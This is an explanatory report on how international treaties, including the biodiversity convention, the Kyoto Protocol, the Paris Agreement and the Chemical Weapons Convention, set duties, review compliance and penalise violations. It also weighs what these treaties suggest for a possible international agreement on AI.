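The United States will probably have no vote on any of this. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. Israel, the other state that voted against the convention, left at the end of 2018. The United States was never a party to the convention, but its departure takes away roughly 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget and makes it harder for a later administration to join the convention. UNESCO members can ratify it at any time, whereas under Article 27 a non-member needs an invitation from the General Conference. A protocol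 may be easier to adopt without its most likely opponent. But its rules would then affect the leading American AI companies only through the laws of the countries that ratified it, and the United States could still challenge those laws under existing trade agreements.

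## Why were the biodiversity convention's targets missed?

Unlike the cultural diversity convention, the Convention on Biological Diversity lists many things that governments "shall" do. Article 8 requires each party to set up protected areas, restore damaged ecosystems, control invasive species and pass laws to protect threatened ones. But these duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate", so a government that protects very little can reply that it did what was possible. The same phrase qualifies most of the convention's other main duties.

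The convention's firmer duties are to plan and report. Each party must write a national biodiversity strategy, though only in line with its own "conditions and capabilities", and must report regularly to the others. If two parties have a dispute, one can take the other to a conciliation commission, but the commission's proposals are not binding. The convention has no committee that rules on whether a party has complied.

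The convention opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992, entered into force in December 1993 and has 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). It aims to conserve biodiversity, use it sustainably, and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. Under the third aim, a drug company that develops a medicine from a Peruvian plant should share some of the proceeds with Peru. Developing countries, which have most of the world's species, also secured an article acknowledging that how far they carry out their duties will depend on how much rich countries pay.

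Every member of the United Nations except the United States has joined the convention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 16 votes to 3 in 1994, but opponents who worried about patents, farming and property rights kept it from a vote of the full Senate.

### The Aichi targets

The parties tried to make up for the vague text by setting targets. In 2002 they promised to slow the loss of biodiversity significantly by 2010, but they failed. In October 2010 they met in Nagoya, in Japan's Aichi prefecture, and adopted 20 more detailed targets, most of them for 2020.

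The convention's secretariat found in its final assessment, published in September 2020, that the world had fully met none of the 20 targets and partly met six. It also split the targets into 60 elements. Governments had achieved seven of these, made some progress on 38, and made no progress or lost ground on 13. The secretariat had too little information to judge the other two.

Governments came closest on protected areas, where the target was 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea. A count published in 2021 put the totals at about 16.6 and 7.7 per cent. Even this result is weaker evidence that the target worked than it seems, because protected areas had been expanding for decades before 2010. Joppa and Pfaff's *High and Far* (2009) also found that governments tend to put them on high, steep and remote land, which farmers and loggers were less likely to clear anyway.

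One common explanation is vague wording. The finance target was that funding "should increase substantially from the current levels", which gives a finance ministry no figure to budget for. In *Relating characteristics of global biodiversity targets to reported progress*, Green, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) asked experts to score the wording of each element of the targets and compared the scores with the progress made. Governments had made more progress on elements that the experts considered measurable, unambiguous and realistic. How ambitious an element was made no detectable difference. The result supports clearer drafting, but the study can't rule out that negotiators find it easiest to write clear targets for things governments already intend to do.

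Weak national plans were a second problem. The 20 targets were collective, so no country was responsible for a particular share of the 17 per cent, and each government chose its own national targets. The secretariat found that fewer than a quarter of the national targets matched the global ones well in scope and ambition, and only about a tenth both matched and were on track to be met.

Many developing countries blamed a lack of money, with good reason: some had no staff to survey species or guard reserves. Chayes and Chayes would expect outside help to work in such cases. But a lack of money doesn't explain why governments kept funding activities that could harm biodiversity. The convention's secretariat estimated that they spent roughly 500 billion dollars a year on such support, including some farm and fuel subsidies, while 80 to 90 billion from all sources went to protecting biodiversity.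 Rich countries could have cut those subsidies without outside help, but mostly did not.

Finally, nothing happened to a country that fell short. Penalties alone would not have fixed the problem, because there was no national obligation to enforce. The parties would first have had to divide the global targets among themselves, which they never tried to do.

Conservation saved some species even though every target was missed. Bolam and colleagues (2021) estimated in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* that conservation work had saved between 28 and 48 bird and mammal species since 1993, the year the convention took effect. Some of this work would have happened without a treaty. The Puerto Rican parrot, one of the species saved, survives largely because of a breeding programme that the United States, which is not a party to the convention, began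 about two decades before it.

### What changed in 2022

In December 2022 the parties replaced the Aichi targets with the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, over an objection from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has 23 targets for 2030, several of them numerical. Governments are to conserve 30 per cent of land and sea, restore 30 per cent of degraded ecosystems and cut harmful subsidies by at least 500 billion dollars a year. Developed countries are to give developing countries at least 20 billion dollars a year by 2025 and 30 billion by 2030.

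The parties also changed how they track progress, adopting a common set of indicators and scheduling global reviews for 2026 and 2030.

| | Aichi targets (2010) | Kunming-Montreal framework (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 20, mostly for 2020 | 23, for 2030 |
| Parties that set matching national targets | About half by 2020 | 89% by October 2026 |
| Parties that updated their national plan on time | About 35% (deadline after five years) | 15% (deadline after two years) |
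| Review | Secretariat assessments in 2014 and 2020 | Reviews by the parties in 2026 and 2030 |
| Penalty for missing a target | None | None |

The framework is a decision of the conference of the parties, not a treaty, so states did not ratify it. The only binding duties behind it are the qualified ones in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. In Rome in 2025, the parties settled how the global review would work and repeated an earlier promise that it would be "facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive". A party "may" take the outcome into account when it next revises its plan, but it does not have to.

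Most governments missed the first deadline. The parties had asked for updated national plans by October 2024, and only 15 per cent submitted them on time. Carbon Brief reports that 44 of the 196 parties had submitted plans by the end of that autumn's meeting in Cali, Colombia. Some large economies said they had needed more time, and developing countries said the promised funding had not arrived. Dunne (2026), in *COP17*, counted 113 plans two years after the deadline, or 58 per cent of parties. Russia, Peru and South Africa were among those that had still not submitted one. National targets are less work, since a government can list goals without explaining how it will reach them. At least one such target had come from 175 parties.

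### The Yerevan review

The first global review of progress took place at COP17, the seventeenth conference of the parties, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The evidence came from a secretariat report that drew on national reports from 129 parties. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) condenses that report. No target showed fully positive progress, and governments will miss all of the 2030 targets unless progress speeds up rapidly.

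In the secretariat's analysis, governments considered 50 per cent of their national targets on protected areas achieved or on track, the highest share, compared with 33 per cent for finance, 29 per cent for sustainable consumption and 26 per cent for harmful subsidies. *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026), the Convention on Biological Diversity's announcement of the final report, lists targets that need action beyond environment ministries among those furthest behind. This is again what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict, because an environment minister can designate a park but has to fight the agriculture and finance ministries over subsidies.

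These percentages probably overstate the parties' progress. Governments assess themselves against their own national targets, which are often narrower than the global ones, so a country that set itself an easy goal can truthfully report that it is on track. IIED's *Compromises, challenges and more unfinished business at COP16's reconvened biodiversity talks* points out that the review relies heavily on what governments submit and that contributions from outside groups need a government's approval. Landry, Kok and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing the biodiversity Global Review to strengthen CBD effectiveness*, were uncertain whether the national targets and actions would add up to the global targets even if governments carried them out. The secretariat says it is too early to detect any effect on species or ecosystems.

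The parties responded with the "Yerevan Pathway", a list of priorities up to 2030 that adds no new targets, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026). In the review decision, they noted "with deep concern" that they would miss the existing targets unless they sped up. Eco-Business' *COP17* criticizes the meeting for ending with few concrete steps against the causes of biodiversity loss.

Much of the argument was about money. Developed countries had probably missed their 20-billion-dollar target for 2025, according to the secretariat's summary, though some figures are still to come. Governments and funds announced nearly 2 billion dollars in Yerevan, including private capital. Some developed countries wanted emerging economies to start paying too. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that, as a compromise, countries willing to become donors can "signal interest" in confidential talks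 before the next meeting, in Ecuador in 2028.

The framework has improved the information available. Far more governments have matched their national targets to the global ones than did under the Aichi plan, and they now report on common indicators. But the secretariat warned the parties in 2014 that they were not on course for the Aichi targets, and they still missed them. They have also done little so far about the latest warning.

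### The two protocols

The parties have also written binding rules in protocols to the convention. The Cartagena Protocol (2000) covers living genetically modified organisms that cross borders. Before the first shipment of modified seed for planting, for example, the exporter must notify the importing country, which has 270 days to approve, refuse or ask for more information. It may refuse even when the science is uncertain. A much lighter rule covers grain for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade. Governments that approve such a crop at home must post the decision on a shared website, and shipping papers must state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms.

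That lighter rule was a concession to the Miami Group, an alliance of grain exporters made up of the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Most of them then stayed out. Canada, Argentina and Chile signed but have not ratified, Australia never signed, and the United States cannot join because it is not a party to the parent convention. More than 170 others have joined, including Brazil, another of the largest exporters.

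The absences have a limited effect because importing countries control their own borders. An American seed company selling to a party must still satisfy that party's regulators. After the protocol was agreed, over a hundred developing countries drafted biosafety rules with UN help. Many had none before, so these rules may be the clearest effect of any of the convention's instruments.

The absences did matter at the WTO. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving modified crops, and the EU cited the protocol in its defence. The panel ruled in 2006 that it did not have to take the protocol into account because some WTO members, including the three complainants, were not bound by it. It also found that the EU had caused undue delay.

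The Nagoya Protocol (2010) adds detail to the convention's third aim, and about 140 parties have ratified it. A company or researcher who wants a genetic resource needs the consent of the country that provides it and a contract on sharing the benefits. Countries where the research takes place must check that users obtained their samples legally. The protocol has been hard to apply to genetic sequences, which anybody can download without a physical sample. In 2024 the parties therefore set up the Cali Fund, to which companies that profit from such data "should" contribute but don't have to. Two years later, Carbon Brief found it nearly empty.

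### Seeds that cannot be replanted

The parties have twice tried to hold back a new technology by a decision, without a treaty. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company, Delta and Pine Land, received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seed. The company would treat the seed with a chemical before selling it. The crop would grow normally, but its seed would not, so farmers would have to buy new seed each year. Campaigners named the technology "Terminator".

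In May 2000 the parties recommended that governments not approve such seeds for field tests without adequate scientific data, or for sale until strictly controlled assessments had shown how to use them safely. In 2006 Australia, Canada and New Zealand backed wording that would have allowed case-by-case assessment, but the other parties rejected it.

Nobody has ever sold the seeds, but the order of events suggests that the decision was not the reason. Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, publicly promised not to commercialise sterile-seed technology in October 1999, seven months before the decision. Its promise followed a campaign by farmers' groups and an appeal from the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a major funder of crop research. The decision also had no force in the United States, where Delta and Pine Land could have sought approval. The company said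 that it meant to continue, but it brought nothing to market. The system needed several inserted genes to work together reliably, and seed companies could already use patents, contracts and hybrid varieties, whose offspring grow poorly, to stop farmers replanting.

The decision may later have helped keep the technology off the market. India banned it by law in 2001 and Brazil did so a few years later, which closed two very large seed markets. Both countries had strong farmers' movements that might have won a ban anyway. Either way, the companies were giving up a product they could do without.

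### Climate geoengineering

In 2010 the parties "invited" governments to consider guidance on geoengineering, meaning large-scale intervention in the climate, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Under the guidance, no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place without an adequate scientific basis, except for small, controlled experiments. People often call this a moratorium, although it was only an invitation. The parties later asked governments what they had done in response, and very few had replied by 2016.

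An earlier decision, on adding iron to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide, had already delayed an experiment without stopping it. In 2008 the parties asked governments to prevent this practice, except for small studies in coastal waters. In January 2009 a German and Indian research ship was about to pour several tonnes of iron into the Southern Ocean. Germany's environment ministry objected, citing the decision, and the research ministry suspended the experiment, then let it proceed after outside reviews.

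In 2012 a company working with Russ George, an American businessman, dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off the coast of British Columbia without any such review. Canada is a party to the convention, and press reports that October said Canadian officials had known of the plan in advance, but they investigated only after the dumping.

No government has yet tried to cool the planet on a large scale. The decision is only one possible reason, and probably a minor one, since the technology is immature, its side effects are uncertain and the politics are unpleasant. When Harvard researchers planned to test equipment over Sweden in 2021, the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region.

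The best evidence that the decision had some influence comes from Mexico. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide there without asking permission. In January 2023 Mexico's government announced that it would ban such experiments, citing the convention's moratorium. Within weeks the company was launching balloons from Nevada, in the United States, the only UN member state that has never joined the convention.

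## What happened when climate treaties replaced binding targets with national pledges?

Governments opened the climate convention for signature at the Rio summit in June 1992, alongside the biodiversity convention. Both relied on broad duties, national reports and regular conferences. The climate parties later set stricter targets than the biodiversity parties ever did, adopting a protocol that gave each rich country a binding emissions limit, with penalties for exceeding it. The protocol never limited the two largest emitters, the United States and China, and in 2015 governments replaced its approach with pledges that each country writes for itself.

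The convention aims to keep atmospheric greenhouse gases below the level at which they would interfere dangerously with the climate. Rich countries agreed to adopt policies "with the aim of" returning their emissions to 1990 levels, a phrase so loose that a government could hardly breach it. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal, and every other UN member eventually joined. American emissions still grew by more than a tenth during the 1990s.

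### Kyoto's targets and Russia's veto

At the first conference of the parties, in Berlin in 1995, governments agreed that these duties were too weak and began to negotiate limits for rich countries only. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits for 38 developed and former communist countries, which together were to bring their average emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. China, India and other developing countries had no limits.

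Under its minimum participation clause, the protocol could take effect only after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including rich and former communist countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. Negotiators wanted to avoid a treaty that bound only small emitters.

The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto meeting, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any agreement that limited the emissions of rich countries but not developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, blames the negotiators for misjudging what American politics would allow. The exemption for China let opponents argue that the protocol would handicap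 American industry while China went on burning coal.

Without the United States, the remaining countries accounted for 64 per cent of the emissions that counted towards the protocol's entry into force. Russia accounted for 17 per cent, so the protocol could not take effect without it, and the Russian government used this as leverage. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Putin announced that Russia would speed up its decision on Kyoto. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Ratifying required little of Russia, because its target was to stay at its 1990 level and the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions by more than a third.

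### The compliance committee and Canada's exit

Each country with a target received an emissions allowance in tonnes for the five years. It could emit less and sell the spare tonnes, or emit more and buy units from other countries or from projects that cut emissions in the developing world. A compliance committee had one branch to help countries in difficulty and an enforcement branch to rule on breaches.

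If a country with an allowance of 500 million tonnes emitted 600 million and did not buy units to cover the difference, the enforcement branch would deduct 130 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period, or 1.3 tonnes for each excess tonne. The country would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance and would lose the right to sell allowances.

The deduction was weaker than it looks, because it came out of an allowance that the offending country had yet to negotiate. The country could hold out for a generous allowance or refuse to take a second target. The penalty's legal force was also doubtful, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any penalty with binding consequences. At their 2005 meeting in Montreal, the parties had before them a Saudi proposal for such an amendment and a draft decision, the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating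 to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005). They adopted the penalties by decision and never passed an amendment.

The loss of trading rights mattered more in practice. Under the rules in the UNFCCC's *Compendium of draft decisions forwarded for adoption* (2005), a rich country could trade units only if it measured and reported its emissions properly. In April 2008 the enforcement branch suspended Greece, whose measurement system had fallen below the standard. Greece fixed the problem and regained its rights that November. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine later went through the same process. The committee could suspend trading rights quickly, and governments wanted to keep them. Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, judges that the system only partly achieved its aim of leaving compliance to independent experts and fixed rules. Even so, the system went well beyond anything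 in the biodiversity or cultural diversity conventions.

Canada avoided the larger penalty by leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Its target was a 6 per cent cut from 1990 levels, but its emissions had risen well above them. It gave notice on 15 December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later under the protocol's rules, according to the United Nations' official notice, *Canada* (2011). That was 16 days before the commitment period ended. Peter Kent, the environment minister, argued that the protocol could not work because it did not commit the United States or China to any cuts, IISD (2011) reported. He also said that leaving saved 14 billion dollars in penalties, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol*. The protocol had no fines, so the figure is better understood as the likely cost of buying enough emission units abroad. Dufour (2012), in *Le retrait du Canada du Protocole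 de Kyoto*, concludes that the withdrawal was legal.

Countries could also stay in the protocol without accepting a new target. Japan, Russia and New Zealand did so when the parties agreed in 2012 on a second period, running to 2020. Countries ratified the amendment that created this period so slowly that it entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

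All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period formally complied, according to the final data examined in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Nine of them emitted more than their allowance at home but bought enough units to comply.

Most of this success resulted from the Soviet collapse. The 36 countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the spare allowances that Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries held because their industries had shrunk before the protocol was drafted. They estimate that the group would have met its total even if the United States and Canada had taken part. The combined target was therefore shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, though some countries' individual targets were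 demanding, and Canada left rather than meet its own.

Researchers disagree about what emissions would have been without the protocol. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr addressed the selection problem by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto targets. They reasoned that a government's liking for treaties should not otherwise affect its emissions. They found that the targets cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. But the countries' carbon footprints, which include emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall, so some of the pollution had in effect moved abroad.

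Later researchers compared countries that had targets with weighted combinations of countries that did not, chosen to match their earlier emissions trends. Nada Maamoun (2019) also found a reduction of about 7 per cent for the group. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) examined the large emitters individually and found hardly any reduction. It seems most likely that the targets modestly reduced domestic emissions, but this is uncertain. World emissions kept growing by about 1.7 per cent a year until 2015.

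Kyoto's most lasting effect may have been on European law. The EU started a carbon market in 2005, partly to meet its Kyoto target, and the market outlived the protocol's limits. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) estimated that it kept the EU's emissions about 3.8 per cent lower between 2008 and 2016 than they would otherwise have been. In this case the treaty led governments to pass a domestic law that imposed fines on companies, which no international committee could have done.

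### What the Paris Agreement makes binding

Attempts to replace the Kyoto Protocol with a broader treaty that also set binding limits failed, most publicly in Copenhagen in 2009. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 dropped binding limits. It is still a treaty, but most of its binding duties concern procedure.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with targets | 38 developed and former communist countries | All parties |
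| Who sets the target | Negotiators, jointly | Each government, for itself |
| Duty to meet the target | Binding | Not binding |
| Condition for entry into force | 55 parties, including rich countries with 55% of that group's 1990 CO2 | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions |
| Time from adoption to entry into force | Over seven years | Under eleven months |
| Response to a missed target | 1.3-for-1 deduction, loss of trading rights | Expert review, no penalty |

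Article 2 of the Paris Agreement sets a collective goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. No country is responsible for a particular share of that goal.

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement contains the main duties. Each party "shall" prepare, submit and maintain successive pledges, called nationally determined contributions, and must submit a new one every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" what it pledged, so it has to try but does not have to succeed. Each new pledge "will" go beyond the last one, though lawyers disagree about whether "will" creates a duty or states an expectation.

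The negotiators chose these verbs with the US Senate in mind. In the final draft, developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead with economy-wide targets. American officials objected on the last day that this would create a new legal duty, which President Obama might not have been able to accept without the Senate's approval. Minutes before the parties adopted the text, the secretariat announced the change to "should" as the correction of a technical error.

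Under Article 13, parties must regularly report their emissions and their progress towards their pledges, and outside experts review the reports. Article 14 sets up a global stocktake every five years, which assesses collective progress rather than each country's. The first one ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement creates a committee of experts that must operate in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. If a government fails to submit a pledge or a required report, the committee can open a discussion with that government on its own initiative, but it may not judge whether the pledge is ambitious enough.

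Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains that the Paris Agreement relies on political pressure. This pressure may be weak because governments may hesitate to criticise others for falling short if doing so would draw attention to their own record. Even the duty to submit pledges on time has proved hard to uphold. Only 13 parties met the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 pledges, and about two thirds of countries had submitted one by autumn 2026.

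### How much warming the pledges would prevent

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, which estimates how much warming to expect by 2100 under governments' current policies, and how much if governments also keep their pledges. *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (UNEP, 2025) gives the figures for two years, and *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) gives the latest.

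| UNEP report | Warming under current policies | Warming if governments keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.5–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to Reuters. The forecast has fallen by more than a degree in the eleven years since, but it has stopped improving. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of the drop in 2025 to a new way of calculating the projections. The pledge figure rose in 2026 because the United States had formally left the agreement and UNEP had revised its estimates of past emissions.

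The 2026 figures also suggest that the current pledges would add little to existing policies. If every government kept its promises, warming would be only 0.2°C lower than under the policies already in place, though earlier pledges may have contributed to those policies. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the pledges would cut emissions by 11–15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's most ambitious remaining path, in which warming passes 1.5°C and returns to it by 2100, requires a 45 per cent cut.

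Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They have grown by 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade, roughly half the earlier rate, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Over that decade emissions fell in 63 countries and rose in 124.

It is hard to say how much of the slowdown the agreement caused. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, mainly because they became cheap. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. Much of the groundwork came before 2015, when German subsidies created a market for panels and Chinese factories mass-produced them. A government that now replaces a coal plant with solar panels may be doing so only to save money. The 4°C starting point was a forecast, and it may have assumed more growth in coal than would have happened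 even without the agreement. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but many governments would have adopted some of those policies without a treaty.

The Paris Agreement's influence is easier to trace in targets than in emissions. When the parties adopted it, they asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, for a report on 1.5°C. The 2018 report concluded that carbon dioxide emissions would need to reach net zero around the middle of the century. The British government then asked its official climate advisers to reconsider the national target in light of the agreement, and in 2019 Parliament raised the legal target for 2050 from an 80 per cent cut to net zero. Many other governments announced similar goals in the next few years. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer list six ways in which such goals might change policy, which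 would include effects of this kind. Setting a target for 2050 is much easier than reaching it, though, and British emissions had been falling since long before 2015.

### The American exits

The Paris Agreement's exit clause has proved easy to use. A party may give notice three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and it leaves a year after giving notice. These waiting periods delayed the first American exit until November 2020, the day after President Trump ran for re-election. The second exit took exactly a year from the notice of 27 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). No other country has left the agreement twice, according to *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026).

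On 7 January 2026 President Trump went further and ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 convention and the IPCC, according to *STATEMENT* (2026) from the World Resources Institute, a research group that opposed the move. The UN received notice of withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be valid or the president would need a new two-thirds vote.

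Borenstein quotes Anne Olhoff, the UNEP report's lead author, who expects the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. Leaving the treaty did not directly cause this increase, since the United States had no binding target under it. The administration left the agreement for the same reasons it was changing energy policy at home. The larger worry, as the climate scientist Johan Rockström suggests, is that other governments will now do less, though no others had left the agreement by January 2026.

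### The World Court's 2025 opinion

Governments have usually understood the Paris Agreement to let each country decide the content of its pledge. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, took a stricter view in its opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The UN General Assembly had asked for the opinion at the request of a group of countries led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state threatened by rising seas.

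The judges held unanimously that a government's freedom to set its pledge is limited. The pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the 1.5°C goal. Governments must also make a serious effort to carry out their pledges, under a standard of care the judges called stringent. A country breaks the law if it makes no real effort, but not if it tries properly and still misses its target.

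The Court held that customary international law requires every state, whether or not it belongs to a climate treaty, to take care to prevent significant harm to the environment, including by regulating private companies. It rejected the argument of several large emitters that the treaties contained all of their legal duties on climate change. Licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production could breach the duty. A state in breach must stop, and may owe compensation if the injured country can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and its losses.

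On this reading, the United States still has climate duties after leaving the treaties. But the advisory opinion is not binding, and it does not say how large any country's emissions cuts should be. The United States also withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's authority in the 1980s, so other states would struggle to sue it there. The opinion is more likely to matter in national courts, where people already sue their own governments over climate policy.

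### Proposals for a Paris-style AI agreement

Some writers on AI see the Paris Agreement as a model. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations) that it combines voluntary commitments, regular updates, measurement and wide membership, and can adapt to events. An AI agreement like this could start with modest promises and strengthen them as governments learned more. The Paris Agreement entered into force within a year of its adoption, with both the United States and China as parties, and the American president could join without a Senate vote.

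Palacio would also add features from nuclear arms control, including independent testing of dangerous systems, mandatory incident reporting, protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and political bodies able to impose consequences on governments that ignore their commitments. Imposing consequences would be a large departure from Paris, whose drafters avoided penalties so that countries would join. An agreement with all these features would probably face the objections that kept the United States out of Kyoto.

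Broad membership like that of the Paris Agreement would also be less valuable for AI. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate treaty needs nearly all of them, and weak duties may be an acceptable way to get them to join. Perlo points out that a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced AI. An AI agreement that gained another 150 members by requiring little of anyone would leave most frontier development unchanged.

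A further objection is that pledges suit gradual harms better than a race between AI developers. UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at the current rate raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. A government that submits a weak pledge does damage roughly in proportion to its emissions, and it can submit a stronger one in the next round. A developer that skips safety tests to release a model first might cause serious harm before any review, and it could force competitors to skip tests too. Perlo adds that the climate parties needed 21 annual conferences to reach even the Paris Agreement.

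Cheaper solar panels have made climate pledges easier to keep each year, even for governments that care little about the treaty, but falling costs may have the opposite effect on AI pledges. Cheaper computing and better training methods put a given capability within reach of more developers, so a promise to hold it back would become harder to keep. Restraint on AI also looks more dangerous to the governments concerned. Harvard International Review notes that many Americans fear regulation would give Chinese companies an advantage, and suggests that both countries may be less willing to limit themselves on AI than on emissions.

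The objection is weaker for the slower parts of AI policy. Governments could promise to publish their rules for frontier developers or to report serious incidents, and improve on those promises every year instead of every five. Harvard International Review finds that most experts who compare the two fields would rather create a scientific body like the IPCC to track AI development than copy any of the climate treaties. Perlo wants governments to start drafting binding text now, while they still disagree about the risks, as the climate parties did in Berlin.

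## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention check and punish violations?

Unlike the Paris Agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same ban on every party and provides for international inspections and penalties. It opened for signature in January 1993, after more than two decades of talks, and entered into force in April 1997.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, administers the convention. All the parties meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties and elect an Executive Council of 41 states, which handles compliance between conferences. A Technical Secretariat of roughly 500 people, led by a Director-General, carries out the inspections. The convention had 193 parties in November 2025, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). The four states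 that had not joined were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

### A ban defined by purpose

In Article I, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. It must also destroy any it has. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use in war, and many governments kept stockpiles in case an enemy broke the ban.

Under the Convention, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A tonne of chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in a barrel bomb.

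This wording covers poisons the drafters never considered. In February 2026 five European governments announced that someone had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, with epibatidine. The toxin, first found in a South American frog, is on none of the convention's lists. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, replied that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under the ban, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

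Inspectors can't observe a purpose, though, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments must report and which plants inspectors visit. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

| Category | Examples | Reason for inspection | Industry inspections in 2025 |
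|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Little or no peaceful use | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Dangerous, with modest commercial use | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Past or possible weapons that industry makes in bulk | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Many ordinary organic chemicals | Equipment that could make weapons | 130 |

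The convention supervises riot control agents such as tear gas much less strictly. Police may use them, but armies may not use them "as a method of warfare". Each government must declare which agents it holds but need not accept regular inspections of its stocks. Arias told the parties in 2025 that the Secretariat therefore could not verify that governments used these chemicals only for policing.

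### Declarations and routine inspections

A new party must first declare its chemical weapons and any plants that have made them since 1946. It then reports every year on industrial plants that handle chemicals above set thresholds. Each government must pass laws requiring its companies to supply this information. By late 2025, 131 parties had comprehensive laws and 62 had partial laws or none.

Inspectors watched the destruction of declared weapons closely, often staying at the site while the work was under way. Inspections of industry are lighter. A plant that makes Schedule 2 chemicals gets 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days. Schedule 3 plants and plants in the unlisted group get five days' notice and a visit of one day. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also take samples, but the Secretariat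 planned only six sampling missions in 2025.

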